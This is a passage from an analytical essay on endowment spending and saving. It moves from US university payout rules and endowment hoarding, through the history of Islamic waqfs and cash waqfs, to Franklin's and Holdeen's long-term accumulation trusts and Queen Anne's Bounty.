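| 2 billion dollars or more | 8.7% | 3.0% | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| 1 to 2 billion | 7.8% | 2.3% | 5.2% | +0.1% |
| 500 million to 1 billion | 7.4% | 2.5% | 5.1% | −0.2% |
| 100 to 500 million | 7.1% | 3.1% | 5.0% | −0.3% |
| Under 100 million | 6.2% | 5.5% | 5.0% | −1.3% |

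In this period 85% of the endowments grew faster than inflation, including those of all 22 colleges in the richest group. Avery and colleagues think this growth conflicts with the goal of only maintaining an endowment's real value. But under Tobin's principle gifts may enlarge a fund, and gifts account for the growth at most of these colleges. Only the richest group clearly saved more than the principle requires, by about one percentage point a year.

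The filings also suggest that colleges roughly follow a formula. Avery and colleagues estimated the weights of a Stanford-style mix from each college's own record, then simulated its spending. The simulated endowment ended within 10% of the real one in 83% of cases. This is a lenient test because they fitted the weights to the same years they simulated.

Trustees also change their formulas. Keith Brown and Cristian Tiu, cited by Avery and colleagues, found that only half of institutions kept a single rule from 2003 to 2011. In an average year, a quarter of institutions reported a new approach or a new target rate. A payout formula is a much weaker commitment than a donor's restriction because the trustees it is supposed to bind can change it at their next meeting.

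### Spending after a market fall

The tax filings cannot show how colleges respond to a crash, because the two bad years came at the beginning and end of the period they cover. In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010) studied about 200 American doctoral universities from 1987 to 2009, a period that includes both the collapse of technology shares and the global financial crisis. They compared universities of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year, whose endowments had gained or lost different amounts, and they controlled for each university's permanent characteristics.

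Universities tended to pay out what their formulas prescribed after gains, but many paid out less than that after losses, which made the cuts deeper than they would have been under a three-year average. After an endowment loss equal to 10% of a university's budget, the number of tenured and tenure-track faculty fell by 2.9% in the same year and by another 6.1% in the next. Cuts were similar among secretaries and maintenance workers, while the number of administrators did not change. Gains did not lead to more faculty.

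Brown and colleagues call this behaviour "endowment hoarding". They borrow the idea partly from Hansmann, who argued that universities often treat an endowment as a goal in itself. In *Scarcity amidst wealth*, Conti-Brown likewise argues that elite universities spent too little during the financial crisis, and suspects that administrators value a large endowment as a status symbol.

Deep cuts could also be prudent if trustees were protecting a level of spending that the university cannot safely fall below, in which case *endowment hoarding* would be the wrong name for them. *Dynamic spending and portfolio decisions with a soft social norm* (2022) applies this reasoning to Norway's fund and recommends cutting spending by a larger percentage than the fund has lost, to reduce the risk of a worse shortfall later.

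The extra cuts came entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10% of its value when the current president took office. This is hard to explain by prudence, since a careful trustee has no reason to care about that date. A president might care, however, because he or she does not want to leave behind a smaller fund than the last president did. The study also concluded that legal limits on spending could not explain the pattern. Together, these results make a good case that vanity plays some part, at least in universities near that benchmark.

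Philip Dybvig, a finance professor, proposed a way to avoid cuts altogether. Dybvig (1998), in *Using Asset Allocation to Protect Spending*, divides the fund into two parts. One holds enough safe assets to pay for current spending forever, and the other is free to take risks. If W is the value of the fund, S its yearly spending and r the safe real interest rate, then

safe part = S / r

risky part = W − S / r

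Under Dybvig's rule, spending never falls, and it rises only when it would otherwise drop below a minimum percentage of the fund. His historical tests assumed a 3.5% return on safe assets and a minimum of 1.5%. With these figures, a fund of 1,000 million starts by spending 15 million a year, with 429 million in safe assets and 571 million in shares. If shares fall by 25%, the fund is worth 857 million and still spends 15 million. Even if the shares became worthless, the safe assets would still earn 15 million a year. When spending rises, the trustees move money from shares to safe assets to cover the increase.

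This protection reduces the first payout from 50 million to 15 million. The strategy also does worse than a conventional one when markets repeatedly rise and fall. Dybvig considered letting spending decline by up to 5% a year, which allows a much higher initial payout, but the result looked almost the same as ordinary practice.

Dybvig's fund would lose its share of wealth more slowly than a conventional endowment, but the advantage is smaller than the difference in their payout rates. If stocks earn 7% a year after inflation, holding 43% of the fund in assets that earn 3.5% lowers its return by 1.5 percentage points a year. With its 1.5% payout, the fund would fall behind an owner who holds only stocks and spends nothing by about 3% a year. A university that held only stocks and paid out 5% would fall behind that owner by 5% a year.

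He also warned that a fund can be ruined by relying on the usual calculation, which compares spending with the average return. A fund with an average return of 10%, inflation of 3% and spending of 4.5% appears to gain 2.5% a year. But if its returns have a standard deviation of 30%, the swings in value reduce its compound growth by about 4.5 percentage points a year, as explained for Norway, and its real value almost certainly shrinks towards zero.

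### Larger endowments and higher returns

In the tax filings, the colleges with the largest endowments earned about 2.5 percentage points more per year than those with the smallest. Thomas Piketty found a similar pattern among 850 American universities from 1980 to 2010 and used it to argue that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones. The average real return was 8.2% a year, with endowments under $100 million earning 6.2% and those of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earning 10.2%. Avery and colleagues also cite Lerner, Schoar and Wang, who found that larger endowments grew faster from 1992 to 2005, mainly because they earned higher returns.

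If two funds pay out at the same rate and one earns 2.5 percentage points more a year, the ratio of their sizes doubles in about 28 years. So far, gifts have almost exactly made up for the lower returns of the smallest endowments. Colleges with the smallest endowments received gifts worth 5.5% of their funds each year, compared with 3% for the richest group. From 2008 to 2022, the smallest endowments grew by an average of 134%, and those of the richest group by 116%. These data support Piketty's finding that larger endowments earn higher returns, but not the conclusion that the biggest funds pull away from the rest.

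Large endowments' advantage may also depend on the period. Universities with over 5 billion dollars keep about half of it in alternative investments such as private equity and hedge funds, while those with under 50 million keep 8%, according to the NACUBO-Commonfund survey. These investments did very well for the early adopters. But Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Review of Endowments* reports that in the year to June 2025, the median return in every size group was within 0.7 percentage points of the overall median, and the best-performing quarter of funds held the most publicly traded shares. One year does not outweigh three decades of evidence, but it suggests that size alone does not guarantee a higher return.

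### Whether fairness explains saving

Hansmann doubts that Tobin's concern for later generations explains why universities have endowments. When a university adds to its endowment, it has less to spend on its present students and researchers, or it must charge more tuition. Universities could finance themselves in other ways, such as by borrowing, as private universities in Japan did. And if economic growth will make later students richer than today's, it is odd to ask today's students to save for them in the name of fairness.

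Hansmann found other reasons for an endowment more convincing. It can support a university through hard times, help its reputation survive, protect its intellectual freedom and pass on values the present generation cares about. He was not sure that trustees save for these reasons, and he thought their payout formulas served most of these purposes badly.

The evidence is mixed on whether universities use their endowments to make up for lost revenue. Brown and colleagues found no consistent sign that universities withdraw more when other revenue falls. Withdrawals did grow in 2025, when federal money became less reliable, but most of the increase came from growth in the funds, since the average payout rate rose only from 4.8% to 4.9%.

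In *Endowment Management Based on a Positive Model of the University*, Hoxby (2012) tries to give the explanation that Hansmann found missing. She compares a university to a venture capitalist. It invests money and expertise in students and research that banks cannot judge, and later receives something like a shareholder's return, part of which becomes its endowment. In her model, the university aims to add as much as possible to society's knowledge and skills, so it should spend more now whenever today's projects are worth more than those it could fund later.

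On this view, an endowment that keeps growing faster than the rest of the university is a warning sign. Avery and colleagues quote Hoxby as accepting such growth only if future projects promised much higher returns than current ones and the university could quickly provide the staff and facilities for them without exorbitant cost. She thinks these conditions rarely occur together. Her model does give universities a reason to avoid sudden cuts, such as letting faculty go after a crash, as some did, because expertise is expensive to rebuild.

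Other critics think payouts are too low. Costikyan, a former university trustee writing for the American Council of Trustees and Alumni (ACTA), complained that the university was spending very little from a scholarship fund that Costikyan and a brother had endowed. Tuition rose every year, often faster than inflation, and the trustees approved each increase without discussing whether endowment income could cover the gap. The James G. Martin Center's *The Endowment Trap* argues that a college needs an endowment only for ready cash, for spreading out large donations and for gifts that donors want to last forever, and that many endowments are far bigger than these purposes require.

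Costikyan's account is one person's experience, and the tax filings show average spending of about 5% in every size group, so very low payouts were not the norm. The filings support the complaint best for the richest colleges, which could have spent about a percentage point more each year and still kept up with their costs. It is less clear that students would have benefited. Avery and colleagues cite a study by George Bulman, who found that universities spend more when their endowments grow but do not seem to enrol more students from low-income families.

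None of these critics would welcome the saving needed to hold a constant share of wealth. To keep pace with an owner who earned the same return and spent nothing, the average college in the tax filings would have had to cut its payout by more than a third, to no more than its donors gave. Tobin asked for much less saving than that, and Hansmann and Hoxby think even his standard needs a better justification.

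## The waqf: endowments bound for ever to the founder's terms

Unlike the trustees of a university, the caretaker of a waqf could not, in principle, change the rules for spending, because the founder's instructions remained legally binding long after the founder's death. From about 750 until the nineteenth century, Muslims across the Middle East used waqfs to pay for mosques, schools, fountains, hospitals and inns, and to support themselves and their children.

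### How a waqf worked

In 1570 an Istanbul commoner named İskender turned his house and the orchard around it into a waqf. For the rest of his life he would live in the house and keep the orchard's income. After his death the house would pass to his wife, then to his children and their descendants. If the family died out, the imam of the neighbourhood mosque would get the use of the house in return for reciting a section of the Qur'an every day in front of the neighbours. *Keeping while Giving* (Adıgüzel and Kuran 2024) uses this deed and thousands of others to study what people wanted from their waqfs.

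Other founders followed much the same steps. With few exceptions, the founder was a single person, a Muslim, and the owner of the property. He or she declared, usually in a written deed registered with an Islamic court, that the property was permanently tied to a purpose. The deed set out who should benefit and in what order. It also named the first caretaker, or mutawalli, who was often the founder, and normally gave a rule for choosing later ones. The caretaker managed the property, hired the staff and spent the income as the deed required. In a family waqf, the caretaker usually kept 10% to 15% of the income as pay. A local judge supervised the caretaker and settled disputes. The economist Timur Kuran points out in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East* (2014) that the beneficiaries had no say in choosing or evaluating the people in charge.

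Classical law allowed only land and buildings in a waqf, since a caretaker could spend or lose coins. The poor were the final beneficiaries of every waqf, in case its other purposes came to an end.

A waqf let its founder avoid the Islamic law of inheritance, which reserves two thirds of an estate for relatives in fixed shares and gives a daughter half as much as a son. An owner who endowed property before death could keep it in one piece, favour one child over another or provide for a freed slave. Most jurists accepted family waqfs because they regarded providing for one's family as charity. Some founders used this freedom to include daughters and others to exclude them. In the early nineteenth century, daughters were among the beneficiaries of 98% of family waqfs in Tripoli, Lebanon, but only 12% in Nablus.

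İskender's deed gave his family all the income, leaving nothing to reinvest, so at best his waqf would keep its principal while losing some of its share of wealth to any owner who saved.

### A soup kitchen in Jerusalem

Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, uses research by the historian Oded Peri to follow a much larger waqf over more than two centuries. Hürrem, the wife of Sultan Suleyman the Magnificent, founded it in Jerusalem in 1552 and endowed it with 26 villages, several shops, a covered bazaar, two soap plants, eleven flour mills and two bathhouses. Their revenue paid for a huge soup kitchen, a mosque, and two hostels for pilgrims and travellers. The choice of Jerusalem was almost certainly deliberate, since the Ottomans had conquered the region only a few decades earlier and wanted the loyalty of its Arab population.

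Hürrem's deed named the poor and the weak as beneficiaries, but also true believers who lived near the holy places and kept the religious law. Almost any Muslim in greater Jerusalem could claim to fit one of these descriptions. By the eighteenth century some of the richest families in the area were drawing income from the waqf, and an Ottoman governor had got himself onto its payroll and was using the waqf for patronage. The government in Istanbul tried several times to shorten the list of beneficiaries. But it also found favours to local notables useful, and after every crackdown the managers went back to creating entitlements for the upper classes.

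They could be strict about smaller things. In 1789 some employees wanted the waqf to hire a money changer because its financial turnover had grown, but the caretaker refused because the founder had not provided for such a post. Hürrem's deed could still block a sensible appointment after 237 years, even though it could not keep the money for the needy. It is much easier to check a list of posts against a deed than to prove that a family is not devout.

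### Protection in return for services

Waqfs usually paid little or no tax, yet rulers tolerated them. Kuran explains this as an unspoken bargain. Rulers who ran short of money often confiscated private property, and nobody could rely on their promises to stop. Waqf property was sacred, so a ruler who seized it risked looking impious. In exchange for this protection, rulers expected founders to provide services that the state would otherwise have had to supply. Kuran calls the waqf a "credible commitment device", a means for a state to limit what it can do later. The officials who should have defended the tax base also had their own estates to protect, so they had little reason to close the loophole.

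Waqf status gave property real but incomplete protection from confiscation. Six of Egypt's Mamluk rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs in the two and a half centuries before the Ottoman conquest of 1517. They mostly failed, mainly because judges resisted. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II turned hundreds of waqf-owned villages into state property in the 1470s, but his son gave them back after a strong public reaction.

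To find out what founders offered in return, Adıgüzel and Kuran examined 2,394 deeds from Istanbul, dated between 1453 and 1923. They sampled about half from a 1600 census of waqfs and nearly all the rest from a catalogue of later court records. They left out "state waqfs" like Hürrem's, which rulers, their relatives and top officials founded through a separate procedure. Istanbul had 447 of those and about 17,500 regular waqfs. The table shows which purposes the regular waqfs were supposed to serve from the start.

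| Purpose | Share of deeds |
|---|---|
| Support for the founder | 55.0% |
| Religious services for the living, such as lighting a mosque | 28.3% |
| Prayers, usually for the souls of the founder and family | 28.0% |
| Support for the founder's relatives | 19.0% |
| Other non-religious services | 10.9% |
| Education | 7.9% |
| Support for the poor | 6.1% |

The figures add up to more than 100% because a deed could name several purposes. About two thirds of the waqfs supported the founder, the founder's relatives or both, roughly eleven times as many as supported the poor. Three quarters of the "other" services were water supplies. Even these could benefit the founder, who often put the fountain near home and piped its water indoors.

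The study supports the security part of Kuran's account. Senior male officials made up well under 1% of Istanbul's population but founded 18% of its regular waqfs. They were rich, but also the people a sultan could most easily ruin. Converts to Islam, whom many Muslims distrusted, were especially likely to use a waqf to shelter their own wealth.

The deeds fit less well with the idea that founders provided public services in return for security. The four rows that concern living people outside the family add up to 53%, and some deeds appear in more than one row, so at least 47% of founders promised the public nothing at the outset except, in some cases, prayers. In 2001 Kuran concluded that founders gave up a substantial amount for protection. He relied on Bahaeddin Yediyıldız's study of eighteenth-century Ottoman waqfs, in which only 7% provided nothing outside the founder's family. Adıgüzel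 and Kuran argue that samples like this one overstate public services because they mix regular waqfs with state waqfs, and because scholars often count services that would start only after the founder's family had died out. The exchange of services for security seems to describe sultans' wives and ministers better than İskender, who got much the same protection while giving up very little.

But counting deeds gives an orchard as much weight as a great estate. The deeds for land and buildings do not give a value, and the sample leaves out the largest charitable complexes. Such complexes fed up to 30,000 people a day in Istanbul at the end of the eighteenth century. The study is therefore better evidence of what most founders wanted than of where most of the money went. The food also did not always reach the hungry, because at many public kitchens educated men had priority and the poor ate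 only if something was left.

### What the founder's terms prevented

Suppose a founder endows a caravanserai, an inn for travelling merchants, and two centuries later the trade route moves. A company could sell the inn and invest in a port. The caretaker of a waqf could not even spend the money on another inn, unless the deed allowed it. Kuran calls this principle "static perpetuity". If a founder had specified a cabbage farm, nobody could lawfully turn it into an apple orchard. If she had forgotten about repairs, the caretaker could not cut wages for a while to pay for them. Neighbouring waqfs that each maintained a piece of road or water pipe could not merge or pool their money without permission in their deeds. Ottoman founders usually included a standard list of changes the caretaker could make, but unless they said otherwise, he could use the list only once.

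The strict terms were meant to protect the waqf from the people who would run it after the founder's death. Caretakers and employees might steal from it or neglect it, and judges might let them. In the eighth century, when most people died in much the same economy they had been born into, a founder gave up little by limiting the caretaker's discretion. Kuran argues that the losses from this grew as technology and trade began to change within a single lifetime.

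A corporation can openly rewrite its rules, raise capital from many people and go to court in its own name. Islamic law did not recognise corporations, so the caretaker of a waqf had to sue or defend a case as an individual. European trusts began with similar restrictions, but these loosened much earlier, partly because courts and lawmakers limited founders' control after death.

Caretakers found ways around the terms. One was *istibdal*, the sale of a waqf's property or its exchange for something else. Some founders expressly allowed it, and the caretakers of an Algiers waqf for Mecca and Medina used it to enlarge their endowment between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Without the founder's permission, the usual presumption was that a caretaker could sell a property only after it had stopped earning anything. Exchanges also needed a judge's approval, and some schools of Islamic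 law did not permit them. A corrupt caretaker could bribe the judge to let him exchange a good farm for his uncle's poor one.

Another way was to lengthen leases. A waqf could lease out property for no more than a year, or three years for land, which gave tenants little reason to look after it. Tenants and caretakers therefore signed long contracts that lapsed for a few days at regular intervals and then resumed. The buildings were repaired, but tenants' families began to treat the leases as inheritances and eventually claimed to own the property. By then the waqf could no longer raise the rent or get its property back.

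Some historians conclude from such cases that waqfs were flexible enough. Haim Gerber describes a seventeenth-century mosque whose congregation had moved away. When asked whether its endowment could go to another mosque, a Palestinian jurist answered that there was room for disagreement, which in practice allowed a reasonable transfer. Kuran replies that court records cannot show the changes that caretakers never attempted because they expected a lawsuit. His point is fair, but it makes his theory hard to test, since nobody can count changes that were never attempted.

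He also argues that evasion did lasting damage, because officials who had to get around the law even to repair a roof became used to doing so for their own benefit. He cites an international corruption index from 2000, on which a higher score means less corruption. Western European countries averaged 7.7 out of 10, and five mostly Muslim countries in the Middle East and North Africa averaged 4.3. The comparison adds little to his case, since the two groups of countries differ in many other ways.

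### The cash waqf

Dilgüşâ Hatun, a woman of some rank in Istanbul, endowed 400 kuruş in 1672. Her waqf would lend the money out, and she would live on the income. After her death, the income would pay for prayers for her soul and those of her relatives. If that ever became impossible, the money would go to poor Muslims.

A cash waqf like hers broke the rule that limited waqfs to land and buildings and the rule against charging interest. A few existed as early as the eighth century, but they became common only after Ottoman judges began to authorise them around the 1400s, when credit was expensive. Opponents called them un-Islamic and said the money would do more good in charity or religion. Defenders, who included prominent clerics, conceded that these waqfs violated classical principles. But they argued that anything so popular must be meeting a need, and that their critics knew little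 about history or the practical needs of their communities. By 1600 judges had largely stopped objecting. Cash waqfs made up 36.5% of Istanbul's regular waqfs over the period from 1453 to 1923.

A cash waqf could move its capital from one trade to another by lending to different people, but founders often fixed the interest rate in the deed to keep their funds safe. One deed required loans at exactly 10%, and only to merchants in the town of Amasya. When market rates rose, caretakers in Bursa borrowed from their own waqfs at the fixed rate, lent the money to moneylenders in Ankara and Istanbul at the higher one, and kept the difference. Kuran cites the economic historian Murat Çizakça, who blames fixed rates for the fact that only a fifth of cash waqfs lasted more than a century. If the risk was the same every year, about 1.6% of them disappeared annually.

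Inflation would also have been a danger. A fund that lends 400 kuruş at 10% and spends all the interest still has 400 kuruş at the end of the year. But if prices rise by 2% a year, its real return is only about 8%, so it is spending more than it earns. After a century, its principal would buy about a seventh of what it once did.

### How much property waqfs held

Estimates of the system's size vary widely. The highest figure for the whole Ottoman Empire comes from the Yaqeen Institute's *Financing Kindness as a Society*, a sympathetic history that calls its estimate conservative.

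| Place and date | Estimated holdings of waqfs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire, late 1700s | Income equal to a third of state revenue | Kuran |
| Many parts of the Middle East, around 1800 | A quarter to a third of real estate | Adıgüzel and Kuran |
| Ottoman Empire, early 1800s | More than half of real estate | Yaqeen Institute |
| Greece, 1829 | About a third of the country's area | Kuran |
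| Algeria, mid-1800s | Half of agricultural land | Kuran |
| Tunisia, 1883 | A third of agricultural land | Kuran |
| Turkey, 1923 | Three quarters of arable land | Kuran |
| Egypt, around 1923 | An eighth of cultivated land | Kuran |
| Iran, around 1923 | A seventh of cultivated land | Kuran |

The Turkish figure looks suspicious because it is the highest in the table and comes after almost a century of state takeovers. Kuran admits that some of the estimates rest on debatable assumptions, but he thinks scholars agree on the orders of magnitude.

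Waqfs spent their income but came to own so much because new founders kept adding property and nobody could lawfully take it out. In Egypt, more than twice as many people registered waqfs in the eighteenth century as in the seventeenth. New waqfs increased the group's share of wealth, much as gifts have enlarged American university endowments, even though a single waqf like İskender's could not grow.

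### Why the system ended

In 1630 Koçi Bey, an adviser to the Ottoman palace, urged the state to take over most of the empire's waqfs. He thought the majority were tricks for preserving family fortunes. Later sultans gradually followed his advice. Egypt nationalised the land of existing waqfs in 1812, and newly independent Greece expropriated waqf land in 1829. From 1839 the Ottoman government placed all the empire's waqfs under a ministry, which moved money between them and spent it on new palaces, streetcars and foreign debt. Istanbul's first modern municipality began work in 1856, and over time municipalities took over the services that waqfs had provided.

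Kuran traces the collapse to the founders' fixed terms. He argues that they made waqfs inefficient and encouraged evasion, which discredited waqfs and allowed governments to seize their property with little resistance. Other writers, including Çizakça, say that Middle Eastern modernisers destroyed an egalitarian institution, sometimes with the help of European colonisers.

Fixed terms alone cannot explain the timing, because founders had used them for a thousand years and waqfs had accumulated property for most of that time. Kuran argues that the economy began to change faster, but governments' need for money was also growing. European governments opposed waqfs because they wanted Ottoman debts repaid and because their citizens could not seize waqf property when a borrower defaulted. The ministry spent waqf income on palaces and foreign creditors, so its main aim was not to run services such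 as fountains more efficiently.

People had not given up on waqfs, either. In Istanbul, the number of new cash waqfs reached a second peak around 1850, and Egyptians founded huge new waqfs in the decades after the nationalisation of 1812. These founders evidently still thought a waqf would protect their wealth, though that may have been all they cared about.

The best evidence for Kuran is that governments met little resistance when they took over waqfs in the nineteenth century. Rulers had wanted waqf property for centuries, and judges had stopped the Mamluks from taking it. This time some clerics supported the takeover and objected only when they had something to lose themselves. The number of new land and building waqfs in Istanbul had also been falling since about 1650, long before governments began to nationalise waqfs systematically. This decline is weaker evidence, because owners may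 have found better places for their money. Adıgüzel and Kuran note that lucrative new investments appeared in the eighteenth century and that private property became safer in the nineteenth.

The Istanbul deeds show that few regular waqfs had ever helped the poor, and that new founders became, if anything, more likely to help them after the reforms began. This is evidence against the claim that reformers destroyed an egalitarian institution, at least for regular waqfs.

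Governments ended the old system, and Kuran's theory helps explain why so few people defended it. It is less clear that waqfs would have failed if governments had left them alone. Kuran writes that reformers exaggerated the waqfs' inefficiency and that embezzlement was common in the new administrations. He suggests that, in hindsight, governments might have given caretakers more freedom and taxed family waqfs like other private income. But he doubts that they had much room to do this, because clerics had never produced a plan for modernising the system.

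### Waqfs with boards

Several governments made such reforms in the twentieth century. In 2001, Kuran described the laws in countries such as Egypt, Morocco, Iran and Turkey. Under these laws, a waqf is a legal person that can sue and be sued. Thousands of small donors can set one up together, and so can a company or a government. It can hold cash and shares, and a board can run it instead of a single caretaker. The managers must now seek a good return on the whole fund at an acceptable risk. They can sell the founder's farm and buy shares in a factory, or cut the payroll to pay for repairs.

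In a chapter of a later book, *The Islamic Waqf’s Long Civic Shadow*, Kuran describes the modern waqf as essentially a charitable corporation that governs itself and can last forever. He still blames the old waqf for some of the weakness of civil society in the Middle East, because it gave people little practice in running organisations, and he thinks a century is a short time to learn. Today's founders get a fund that can adapt when circumstances change, but like a university's donors, they have to trust a board whose members they will never meet.

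## Charitable trusts and foundations: compounding for centuries or paying out each year

In June 1789, ten months before he died, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions for the next 200 years. Most founders of waqfs had wanted the income spent every year, but Franklin wanted his two funds to reinvest all their interest for a century before either city spent anything.

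### Franklin's loans to young tradesmen

Franklin had opened his printing business with loans from two friends and wanted to help others in the same way. His *Codicil to his Will* offered loans of £15 to £60 at 5% interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship in the city. Each borrower needed two respectable citizens to vouch for him and repay the loan if he did not. Borrowers repaid a tenth of the principal each year, with interest, and unpaid managers lent the money out again.

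Franklin calculated that £1,000 lent at 5% compound interest would become £131,000 in a hundred years. This assumes that every pound is always on loan, every borrower repays and nobody charges a fee. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works, and he suggested that Philadelphia pipe in water from Wissahickon Creek. The other £31,000 would go back into loans and grow to £4,061,000 over the next century. The city would get £1,061,000 of this and the state £3 million. Franklin admitted that it was perhaps a "vain fancy" to expect the plan to run without interruption for so long.

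Both funds survived but fell well short of Franklin's projections. The history *Ben's Life and Will* converts his first projection into dollars, and *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?* gives most of the results. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, puts his forecast for the second century at $36 million for the two cities together, or $18 million each.

| | Franklin's projection for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
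|---|---|---|---|
| After about 100 years | $582,000 | $391,000 | $172,350 (in 1907) |
| After 200 years | $18 million | almost $5 million | about $2 million |

Boston's fund grew by about 4.6% a year in its first century, less than half a percentage point below Franklin's 5%, but the gap left the fund a third short. Philadelphia's grew by about 3.2% a year up to 1907.

Demand for the loans fell early. In a letter reprinted in *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*, the treasurer of Boston's fund counted 255 loans between 1791 and the end of 1836. Only 91 came after July 1811, so the pace fell from about eight a year to fewer than four. Apprenticeships were disappearing, and Carosa (2017), in *Ben Franklin Trusts*, adds that good borrowers could find better rates elsewhere as the economy developed. Near the end of the century, almost nine in ten of Boston's borrowers left their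 co-signers to repay the loan. The city stopped lending in 1886.

Borrowers defaulted in both cities, and Time's *Ben's Bad Calculation* blames these defaults for draining the funds in the mid-nineteenth century. Boston's fund still came close to its target because its managers collected from co-signers and invested most of the money with a company that looked after the savings of the rich. In Philadelphia, officials failed to press the co-signers in time, and many of the bonds became legally worthless. A Boston banker credited his city's success to "keeping the politicians out" (Carosa, 2017, *The Tale of Two Trusts*).

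That explanation works less well for the second century. Boston's fund was about three times the size of Philadelphia's in 1890 and five times its size fifty years later, but only about two and a half times its size in 1990. The roughly $39,000 that Philadelphia kept after its 1907 payout grew to $2 million, or almost 5% a year. In the last fifty years, Philadelphia lent mostly for home mortgages. The roughly $100,000 that Boston kept grew about 4% a year. Boston had also gone back to lending, with loans to more than 7,000 medical students between 1960 and 1990, according to Mental Floss. American consumer prices rose about thirteenfold between 1913 and 1990, so inflation accounts for well over half of either fund's growth in that century.

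The cities also argued over how to spend the money. Boston first meant to use its share to pay off the debt on a park, but Franklin's heirs sued and tied up the money until 1893. The managers then chose a trade school, as the closest substitute for the apprenticeships that had disappeared. In 1990 Philadelphia planned to spend its $520,000 on promoting tourism, and switched to training young people in trades only after a public outcry. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the city and the state should divide Boston's fund, but the legislature passed a law giving the whole fund to the school. At the time, the state had a two-year budget deficit of nearly $1 billion, according to the book chapter *Bicentennial*.

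Yenawine concludes that the funds demonstrated the virtue of frugality but failed to promote industry, because the managers did not keep lending to people starting out. This seems right, since two city governments kept most of a small sum invested for 200 years, which is more than Franklin counted on, but the loans he cared about had largely stopped within a century.

### Holdeen's thousand-year trusts

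Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer and businessman, was inspired by Philadelphia's fund and thought Franklin's plan should go much further. In a 1912 article, he reported that the fund had grown to $450,000 in a century and later to about $650,000. The real figure was less than half of that.

Holdeen wanted governments to have endowments large enough to abolish taxes. According to the United States Tax Court's *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* (1975), he signed some 186 trust agreements with his daughters and friends. The trusts were to run for 500 or 1,000 years and then give everything to Pennsylvania. He chose Pennsylvania because he believed its law let charitable funds accumulate without limit. Most other places, he noted, allowed accumulation only while an heir was a child.

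One of the agreements, Trust 45-10, dates from June 1945. Its trustees were to pay the American Unitarian Association, a religious body, 1/500 of the trust's income for 1945, 2/500 for 1946 and so on, and reinvest the rest. The Unitarians' share would reach 2% after ten years, half after 250 years and all of the income in 2444.

Holdeen liked to point out that a single cent, invested at 4% for 1,000 years, would become a thousand trillion dollars, when all the property in the world was worth less than one trillion. In 1961 the New York Times warned that a trust of his "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure" (quoted in the blog post *Methuselah Trusts, Compound Interest, and the Silent Legacy of Jonathan Holdeen*). In *Holdeen v. Ratterree*, a ruling on Holdeen's taxes, the federal judge Brennan (1960) found the idea of concentrating the world's wealth in one government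 "not entirely fantastic", because Trust 45-10 had reached about $750,000 in some thirteen years. Holdeen's original gift to it was worth only about $27,000, but investment returns don't explain all of the increase, because the trust had also absorbed an older one and Holdeen and his wife kept adding money in the 1950s.

The comparison with the world's present wealth also ignores economic growth, and Holdeen's rising payments would have slowed the trust down. If the trust earns a return r and lasts T years, its principal grows in year t at the rate

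r × (1 − t/T)

Over the whole term, the principal grows by a factor of e^(rT/2), compared with e^(rT) if the trust reinvested everything. With a real return of 5% over 500 years, the principal grows about 268,000 times. If the world's wealth grows by 3% a year, it grows 3.3 million times over the same period. The trust's share of wealth would rise about sevenfold in the first 200 years, then fall to 8% of its starting level by year 500.

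At a return of 7%, the share would peak at about 300 times its starting level. A trust that started with $750,000 would then have been only as important as a $225 million trust was in the 1950s. For a 1,000-year trust, the peak would be the square of that multiple, or about 92,000 times the starting level. So the fear was reasonable for the longest trusts, provided they could earn four percentage points more than economic growth for centuries. In his 1912 article, Holdeen himself assumed a return of only 3% for two centuries, followed by a gradual decline to 1%.

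The first lawsuits were about tax. The government argued that Holdeen still controlled the trusts and owed tax on their income, and it claimed about $2 million for 1951 to 1957 alone. Brennan held that the accumulation in Trust 45-10 was unlawful, but a court of appeals reversed him. When he asked Holdeen how such a trust could be carried out, Holdeen answered that a court would end it if the sum became excessive.

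A court ended it much sooner. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1964) had held that a charitable trust's accumulations must be reasonable, and that one trust's plan to accumulate its income for 400 years was unnecessary and had no charitable purpose. One of the opinions before the court gave the example of a founder who orders $10,000 to accumulate for 10,000 years. Relying on that case, the Tax Court decided in 1975 that Holdeen's accumulations were void and that the Unitarians were entitled to all the income. It also found that the trusts were genuine and that, for the most part, Holdeen did not owe tax on them.

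In *Trust of Holdeen*, Roberts (1979) decided who should get the money that had already accumulated, over $12 million by one estimate. Nobody in the case defended accumulation for the full 500 or 1,000 years. The trustees asked the court to "prune his scheme, not to uproot it", and Pennsylvania asked it to cancel the accumulation only from then on, so that the state could keep its claim to the past income. Roberts, writing for the court, held that the accumulation had been void since Holdeen created the trusts. All the money went to the Unitarians, because Holdeen had provided that they should receive any income the trustees could not lawfully keep.

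The trusts still exist, but as ordinary endowments. One of them pays Hartwick College in New York about $450,000 a year, and according to Now I Know's *Franklin's Interest*, the principal of about $9 million will fall due around 2936. If the principal never grew and prices rose by 2% a year, it would then buy what 13 cents buys today. Any capital gains the trustees keep would let it buy more.

The courts objected that charity would get almost nothing for centuries. This is a fair objection to Holdeen's deeds, which fixed the delay in advance and left the trustees no way to respond to an emergency. It would be weaker against trustees who could spend at any time and chose to wait.

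### Saving for clergy not yet born

Queen Anne's Bounty, an English church corporation, favoured the future in a less extreme way. It began in 1704, when the queen gave up two taxes on the clergy so the money could go to the poorest parish priests. Velde (2025) reconstructs its investments up to 1793 in *An Institutional Investor in 18th-Century Britain*. Its governors, in practice about seven to ten bishops, had to either hand out each year's tax money or invest it and pay the priests only the returns.

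The taxes brought in about £14,200 a year. If the governors had handed this out, they might have raised every priest to £25 a year, but never higher. Instead they made grants of £200 to buy land, which then belonged to the parish and gave its priest an income for good. Velde's model reduces the choice to one comparison. If a piece of land costs x pounds and yields £1 a year, and the governors value £1 next year at β pounds today, they should buy land whenever

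β > x / (1 + x)

The governors should invest everything if they value future income at more than its market price, and nothing otherwise. If land costs £20 for each pound of yearly income, a 5% return, they should buy if a pound next year is worth more than about 95 pence to them today. The governors chose to buy, and the corporation followed this rule strictly until 1919.

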